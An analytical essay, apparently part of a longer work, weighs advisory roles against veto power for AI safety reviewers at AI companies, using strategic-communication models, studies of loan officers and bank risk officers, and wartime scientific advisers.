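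However, the official would need to receive those findings. NASA's launch director did not receive comparable findings before the Challenger launch. An AI regulator might also have only a few weeks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

A veto would also make companies more reluctant to share what they know. At present, a company that tells an assessor about a worrying test result risks embarrassment. If the same disclosure could block a release, managers would have more reason to keep the result quiet, word the report vaguely or not run the test. Larnder's rules on outside circulation removed a similar reason for his commander to withhold information.

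The effect of a veto depends largely on who has to prove what. If an official can block a model only by showing that it is dangerous, the company benefits from withholding evidence. It loses that advantage if it has to show that the model is safe enough before release, as a shipyard must for a submarine under SUBSAFE. But the company could still choose which evidence to send. If each test has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, a company that runs five independent tests and reports only the best result has a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of being able to report that such a model passed.

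An assessor inside the company could prevent this by checking how many tests the company had run. But if the assessor's report could lead to a block, the company would want to approve few contacts and refuse requests for more records. The assessors at OpenAI need its consent for both the contacts and the records. A government with a veto would have to give assessors access by law and protect employees who talk to them without telling the company first.

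## Does giving up authority buy candour and access?

The wartime case for keeping scientists in an advisory role rested on two claims that its supporters seldom separated. The first was that an adviser without power speaks more frankly to the person in charge, and the second was that officers, aircrew and engineers show more to someone who cannot stop their work. Either could be true without the other. Economists have studied both using mathematical models and the records of banks, where some staff earn bonuses for making loans and others can refuse them.

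### What an adviser can credibly say

The standard model of advice comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). The adviser knows something the decision-maker does not, and they want slightly different things. The adviser can say anything without penalty, and the decision-maker cannot check it before acting.

Suppose the right level of caution about a release lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The adviser knows the right level but wants a level 0.1 higher. The adviser and the decision-maker both measure how bad an error is by its square, so missing by 0.2 is four times as bad as missing by 0.1.

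If the right level is 0.4, the adviser wants 0.5, and would report 0.5 to a decision-maker who believed every number. The decision-maker expects this and subtracts 0.1, so the adviser adds more to compensate, and soon no exact figure is believable. A vaguer message can still work. Let the adviser say only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at c. The decision-maker responds with the middle of the range, which is c/2 after "low" and (1 + c)/2 after "high". An adviser who sees that the right level is exactly c must have no reason to prefer one message to the other. He wants c + 0.1, so that has to lie halfway between the two responses:

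c + 0.1 = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = 0.25 + c/2

This gives c = 0.3, and the decision-maker chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". The adviser prefers 0.15 if the value they see is below 0.3 and 0.65 if it is above, so they cannot gain by lying. A third message would not be credible, because the same condition makes each range 0.4 longer than the one below it, which is four times the difference in aims. Three ranges would need a total length of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the whole scale has a length of 1.

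If the decision-maker picks the middle of a range of length L, the average squared error is L²/12. The expected losses are therefore:

- with no advice: 1²/12 = 0.083
- with two messages: 0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12 = 0.031
- if the adviser decides, and always chooses 0.1 too much: 0.1² = 0.010

The decision-maker does best by handing over the decision, even to someone he knows is too cautious. The lack of trust also hurts the adviser, whose expected loss is 0.041 with two messages but would be 0.010 if he could tell the exact truth and be believed. He would promise to be candid if he could make the promise credible.

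| Difference in aims | Credible messages | Loss with advice | Loss if the adviser decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | None that conveys anything | 0.083 | 0.090 |

Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) showed that this holds more generally. A principal does better to delegate to a better-informed agent than to ask for advice, unless their aims differ too much relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the example, delegation remains better until the difference in aims reaches about 0.29, although credible advice stops at 0.25.

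These results count against the claim about frankness. Advisers have a reason to exaggerate when they must persuade someone else, but not when they make the decision themselves. In the model, advice becomes more informative when the adviser and the decision-maker agree more closely about aims, whoever holds the power.

### Why a veto is worth less than the decision

The usual proposal is to give an AI company's safety team a veto over releases, which would not let the team choose the safeguards or the date. Few people propose letting the team run releases. To model the effect of having only a veto, suppose the manager proposes a level of caution, where 1 means no release, and the adviser either accepts it or stops the release.

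If the manager and adviser never discuss the matter, the manager's best proposal is about 0.34. The adviser vetoes it whenever the right level is above about 0.57, and the expected loss is 0.044, which is worse than with advice alone. If the right level is 0.6, the adviser wants 0.7. Stopping the release is closer to 0.7 than the proposed 0.34 is, so he stops it, although both of them would rather have released the model with moderate precautions. If the adviser can also say "low" or "high" before the manager makes a proposal, the expected loss falls to about 0.027. In this example, a veto combined with advice is slightly better than advice alone but much worse than full delegation, which has an expected loss of 0.010.

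Dessein also studied vetoes, but with the roles reversed. In his model the boss delegates a decision and keeps the right to block it, which usually leaves the boss worse off unless the conflict is extreme. But Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, found that a veto can be better than delegation at any workable level of disagreement if it deters the agent from making poor proposals. Marino's result may suit AI companies better, because the project team usually knows its model better than the safety reviewers do, and a team that expects a refusal may fix the safeguards before asking for approval.

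The form of the decision also matters. In the example, caution is a matter of degree, so a decision-maker can choose slightly less than the adviser recommends. Many release decisions are closer to yes or no. *Accept or reject*, a paper on such decisions, found that if the decision-maker has no information of his own, informative advice leads to the same outcome as giving the adviser the decision. He cannot partly follow a recommendation to stop, and following it is better than guessing. Giving the adviser formal power would then add nothing, provided that the decision-maker knows less than the adviser and has no overriding reason of his own to go ahead.

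### Where a headquarters or a company differs

Several assumptions behind these figures fail in practice, and most of the failures make advice look better than it does in the model.

Commanders and chief executives can check much of what they are told. Blackett's scientists worked from combat records that officers could read, and an AI company's testers have logs and scores. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places the model at one end of a continuum, where lying carries no penalty. At the other end, people can withhold evidence but cannot falsify it. In that case, a chief executive who knows that a test took place can ask for the result and treat a refusal as bad news.

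The model also covers only a single conversation. Basil Dickins advised Harris for more than three years, and over such a period an adviser who exaggerates loses credibility. However, the model assumes that the decision-maker knows exactly how far the adviser's aims differ from his own. A chief executive who hears a warning from the safety team must guess whether its members are reporting a danger or are more cautious than he is, so he may correct for a bias they do not have.

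The model's adviser knows the truth without having to look for it. *Communication with endogenous information acquisition* (Pei, 2015) assumes instead that the adviser must spend resources to learn it, and shows that he then passes on everything he has learned. He has no reason to gather detail he could not credibly use. The decision-maker may still lack information he needs, because the adviser may have decided that a study was not worth doing. The decision-maker would find that harder to notice than a withheld report.

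The model's most serious omission is the adviser's fear. In the model, the adviser shades the truth because he wants a different decision, but Dyson complained that the adviser at Bomber Command softened his advice to please his commander. An adviser without power can still be frightened, and giving him a veto would not by itself protect his job.

Candour can also improve without any change in authority. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008) studied reports by loan officers at a commercial bank, who tended not to report bad news that made them look bad. The bank routinely reassigned borrowers to new officers. When officers expected to hand over a borrower, their reports became more accurate and included more bad news about repayment prospects. Admitting a problem damaged an officer's career less than having a successor discover it. The successor could report bad news in the first six months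 without harming her career, since she had not made the loan.

Rotating safety reviewers might work in the same way, although an AI company would lose some of the familiarity that Schonland thought essential. *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use* (Qian, Strahan and Yang, 2015) found evidence that familiarity helped in Chinese banks. The longer a loan officer had worked with the branch president who approved the loans, the more closely the officer's risk ratings matched how the loans turned out.

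### What a veto-holder would have to find

Suppose 100 planned releases have serious flaws. Staff are open with an adviser who cannot block a release, so he finds 90 of the flawed ones. Managers follow his advice 60 per cent of the time, so they stop 54. Someone with a veto stops every flawed release she finds, so she prevents more of them than he does if she finds more than 54. Even if the veto made staff less open and she missed 35 of the 90 he found, nearly two in five, she would still stop 55.

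The result depends mostly on how often managers listen. If they followed the adviser nine times in ten, he would stop 81 releases, and the veto-holder could lose sight of at most eight flaws and still stop more. If they followed him three times in ten, he would stop 27. A sign-off that a superior can override falls between advice and a veto. If the superior overrides one refusal in five, the reviewer has to find at least 68 flaws to stop more than 54 releases.

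The comparison also has to include harmless releases. Suppose another 900 releases are safe and each reviewer objects to 45 of them by mistake. The veto-holder stops all 45, while managers ignore 40 per cent of the adviser's objections and so stop 27. If the veto-holder finds 70 real flaws, she stops 16 more dangerous releases and 18 more harmless ones than the adviser does. That is a good exchange if a dangerous release does much more harm than a needless delay, as it would for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but a poor one if the faults are minor.

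Using the 60 per cent figure also means assuming that managers ignore advice at random. They are more likely to ignore it when a launch is valuable or a competitor is close, which may be when the model is newest and least understood. If so, the adviser's 54 cases would include fewer of those that matter most.

### The effect of power on finding out and on telling

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, give a reason to expect that a veto-holder would both see less and look harder. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. A boss who is too busy to study a question will approve a well-informed subordinate's proposal for fear of choosing something worse. The subordinate then has real authority without any formal power. Overwork and urgency make this more likely, and both were normal in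 a wartime headquarters. This may explain why commanders so often adopted the scientists' tactical proposals.

In their model, an agent puts effort into finding a good project, and the boss may do the same. If the boss has formal authority and finds the project she prefers, she overrules the agent, and his work is wasted. Suppose she finds her preferred project half the time, and that it gives the agent 40 per cent of the benefit he would get from his own. Finding his own project then benefits him only when she finds nothing, so it is worth half the full benefit. If he has the authority, he gets the full benefit whenever he succeeds. When he fails, he can expect 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of it from her suggestion, so success is worth 0.8. Giving him authority therefore raises his gain from investigating by 60 per cent, and he works harder at it, but the boss loses control over which project goes ahead.

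This is an argument for giving a safety team power, because its members have more reason to spend a month investigating a model if nobody can dismiss the result. Qian and colleagues' study of Chinese banks tests the idea. In 2002 and 2003, after China joined the World Trade Organization, many of the banks gave individual loan officers more authority. The banks' internal risk ratings then became better at predicting both the interest rates on loans and how the loans turned out. That fits the theory, but Chinese banking also changed in other ways during the period, and a loan officer who can approve loans is not in the same position as a reviewer who can refuse them.

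The same theory gives a reason not to give a safety team power, if the team is treated as the boss and the developers as its agents. Suppose a developer expects 30 per cent of the benefit he wants if the reviewers understand the model and have their way, but an 80 per cent chance of the full benefit if they remain ignorant. He will not help them understand the model. If they cannot overrule him, he always gains something from their knowing more, because they can help when he is stuck. Aghion and Tirole therefore predict that an agent whose aims differ greatly from the boss's will tell her more if she has no power over him. Giving up authority loses this advantage when their aims are close, and if telling her takes effort, authority may even lead to more communication.

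This supports the wartime practice better than anything in the models of frankness, but it also narrows the claim. An engineer who wants reviewers to catch a dangerous fault has little reason to hide one, whatever powers the reviewers hold, but a manager with a launch date and a bonus at stake may have much to hide.

### Loan officers and the people who check them

Bank lending to small businesses offers direct evidence that people distort what they show to someone who can refuse. Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, found that loan officers proposed inflated credit ratings for their clients when a second officer had to approve the assessment. The second officers expected this and partly corrected it. More experienced loan officers inflated the parts of the rating that the approvers were least likely to correct.

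A fixed threshold can have the same effect without a human reviewer. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) examines 242,011 applications for consumer loans at a large European bank. A computer rejected applications that scored below a cut-off, and loan officers could not override it. But the officers, who earned fees for completed loans, could change the data and try again. In one case the officer entered debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900, and the system refused the loan. It passed with debts of €10,000 and an income of €1,950. The officer then tried debts of €19,000, which failed, changed them back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

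The number of attempts jumped at the cut-off, and when the bank moved the cut-off, the jump moved with it. An increase of one standard deviation in attempts went with a default rate 10 to 15 per cent higher, after allowing for differences between loans, customers and officers. AI companies that tie safeguards to a test score should expect something similar if the people who run the test also want the model to pass.

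Neither study shows that the bank would have been better off without the check. Berg (2015) came closer to answering that in *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, which used about 75,000 mortgage applications at a European bank between 2008 and 2011. Loan officers could approve the safer applications themselves, while a risk manager in a central office made the final decision on riskier ones, usually within a day or two. In May 2009 the bank extended this rule to more categories of loan, and Berg compared the change in defaults in those categories with the change in categories where the rule stayed the same. He also compared loans just above and just below the cutoff for needing a risk manager's approval. Risk managers' involvement cut the default rate by more than half.

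The effect is visible in the bank's raw figures. After the change, among mortgages worth 90 to 100 per cent of the property's value, 4.36 per cent of those with a credit rating of 5 defaulted within two years. The default rate was 2.54 per cent for those rated 6, which were riskier on paper but needed a risk manager's approval.

Loan officers had reason to hide things from these risk managers, who did not talk to borrowers and depended on the officers for information. The risk managers still improved the results a great deal, although they approved about 80 per cent of what they saw. If rejections alone had halved the default rate, the rejected fifth would have needed a default rate six times that of the approved loans, which would have taken remarkable judgement to achieve. Loan officers probably also became more careful about what they submitted. Berg compared the risk managers to the devil's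 advocate in the Catholic Church, who knew no more than anyone else about a candidate for sainthood but had different incentives. The Church rarely rejected a candidate, because the advocate's presence was enough to make people behave appropriately.

Berg's evidence is the most favourable here to giving a reviewer real power, but it comes from lending, where decisions are numerous and similar and mistakes show up within two years. The study counts the bad loans that risk managers prevented, but nobody knows how many of the borrowers they turned away would have repaid. An AI company makes far fewer releases than a lender makes loans, and each differs from the last, so its staff and reviewers have little chance to learn from refusals.

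### Do risk officers make a bank safer?

While Berg studied decisions on single loans, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, asked whether strong risk staff protect a whole bank. They combined six measures into a yearly index for 72 large American bank holding companies, which held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets in 2007. Four measures concerned the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were the financial experience of independent directors on the board's risk committee and how often the committee met.

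Their main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 per cent of days in a year, which averaged 4.7 per cent. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index had 5.4 per cent lower tail risk the next year in one comparison across banks, and 13.2 per cent lower when they compared each bank with itself at other times. These differences would reduce the average fall from 4.7 per cent to about 4.4 or 4.1 per cent. Banks with a high index in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans and better returns during the financial crisis.

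It is hard to say how much of this the risk officers caused. A bank that becomes more cautious may promote its risk officer and sell its riskiest assets in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that such changes of attitude could not fully explain the result, but thought their effect was very difficult to separate from that of the risk officers. The index also measures a risk officer's standing, such as high pay, which probably makes him hard to ignore but does not show whether he had the power to stop a trade.

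The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave researchers a better test of cause and effect. It required listed American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of directors, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, by Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that had already made them, and with smaller banks just below the committee threshold. It found no sign that the changes reduced risk.

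*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the same researchers, reports the results of 120 statistical tests. Risk was significantly lower after the change in 3 per cent of them, significantly higher in 14 per cent, and not significantly different in 83 per cent. At the usual threshold, chance alone would produce about 2.5 per cent in each direction. The evidence is weaker for risk officers than for committees, because too few banks were near the $50 billion line for the comparison with smaller banks.

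The two findings are compatible. By 2008 every bank in the earlier study had a risk officer of some kind, partly because, as Balasubramanyan and colleagues point out, Ellul and Yerramilli counted posts such as chief credit officer if the holder was responsible for the whole bank. The differences they measured in the crisis years therefore came from rank, pay and the work of the committee. The later study measured whether the post existed. A bank can obey the law by hiring a risk officer and then give that person nothing to do. An AI company could similarly appoint a head of safety whose approval the rules required, but never tell that person about difficult cases.

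A third study is more troubling for supporters of such posts. In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Dobbin, Pernell and Jung (2017) found that after many banks appointed chief risk officers around the turn of the century, their holdings of new and untested derivatives soared. They suggest that the officers favoured these products because they wanted to maximise returns for a given amount of risk. They also suggest that other managers became less careful. Pernell explains in a University of Toronto account that everyone else took the new post as a sign that somebody was already handling risk, and so had less reason to police themselves.

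### Binding powers for AI safety staff

Supporters of binding powers argue that advice loses influence when it is inconvenient. Roko's Basilisk's August 2026 newsletter article *The office with no veto* holds that dividing responsibility works only if the people who carry it also have a budget, a staff and the authority to refuse. A company can weaken its safety office at no immediate cost, because harm that the office prevented never appears in the accounts. The article predicts that warnings will keep arriving as resignation letters. A resignation attracts attention, but each person can resign only once, and the company loses somebody who was willing to object.

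However, a veto does not stop managers from weakening a reviewer's office. They can cut her staff as easily as they can cut an adviser's, and she cannot block a danger that she no longer has the staff to find. Lawfare therefore emphasises the company's basic structure, citing the legal scholar Tallarita, who argues that a chief executive will sweep away any internal team unless some power rooted in that structure can counterbalance him. As evidence, the article notes that almost half of OpenAI's AI safety researchers left after the company replaced its original board. The departures fit his argument, though people also leave for other reasons, and the old board's structural power had not been enough to keep Altman out.

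*The Real Question to Ask About AI Governance*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, makes a more modest demand of companies that use AI as well as those that build it. A company should be able to say who has the authority to stop a model, whether those people know it is their job, and whether they have the standing to do it when it upsets someone else's plans. The findings from the banks suggest that standing is the hardest of these to provide, because a company can quickly write the other two into a policy.

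One objection to a veto is that it dilutes responsibility, as Pernell believes the appointment of risk officers did. In the bank Berg studied, people blamed high defaults on a "failure of risk management" rather than on the loan officers, who therefore had little reason to worry about a loan once a risk manager had approved it. At an AI company, a project leader might stop asking whether a model is safe and ask only whether the safety team will pass it. The wartime rule had an advantage here, since de Guingand could not say that a scientist had approved his decision. Under NASA's technical authority, the programme manager still has to accept the risk.

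A veto also affects who is appointed head of safety. A chief executive risks little by appointing someone independent and awkward to a purely advisory role, but has good reason to choose someone more accommodating if that person could block the company's main product. An independent adviser who finds the problems and argues about them may protect the public better than a compliant officer who has a veto but notices little. A board or trust could make the appointment instead, but it would need to know the candidates well enough to choose.

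Whoever holds the veto also faces commercial pressure. Blocking a release may cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars, and everyone will know who did it, whereas an adviser's objection only takes up some time in a meeting. A veto-holder who owns shares may also lose money, although Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its pause. Thiokol's managers gave way to commercial pressure before the Challenger launch.

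Some writers would therefore involve people with less to gain. Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI race*, accepts that a company may sometimes have to make an important decision without public debate, but wants it at least to include people who have no conflict of interest. Governments have less of a financial stake, but they have conflicts of their own. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) noted that the United States had shown it was able and willing to stop a frontier model from spreading, but had not settled who should make that decision or on what evidence. Axios thought neither companies nor governments would accept the other having sole authority.

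The bank Berg studied handled the pressure partly through pay. Its loan officers earned more for lending more, while its risk managers had a fixed salary and took the blame for defaults. The risk managers also had an implicit commitment to accept a certain share of applications, which was meant to keep them from refusing everything. An AI company could copy the fixed salary by paying its safety reviewers in cash instead of shares, but it would not be sensible to copy the commitment. A bank that decides on thousands of mortgages can expect about a fifth of the risky ones to be bad enough to refuse, but a company with five major releases a year has no reason to think that exactly one of them should fail.
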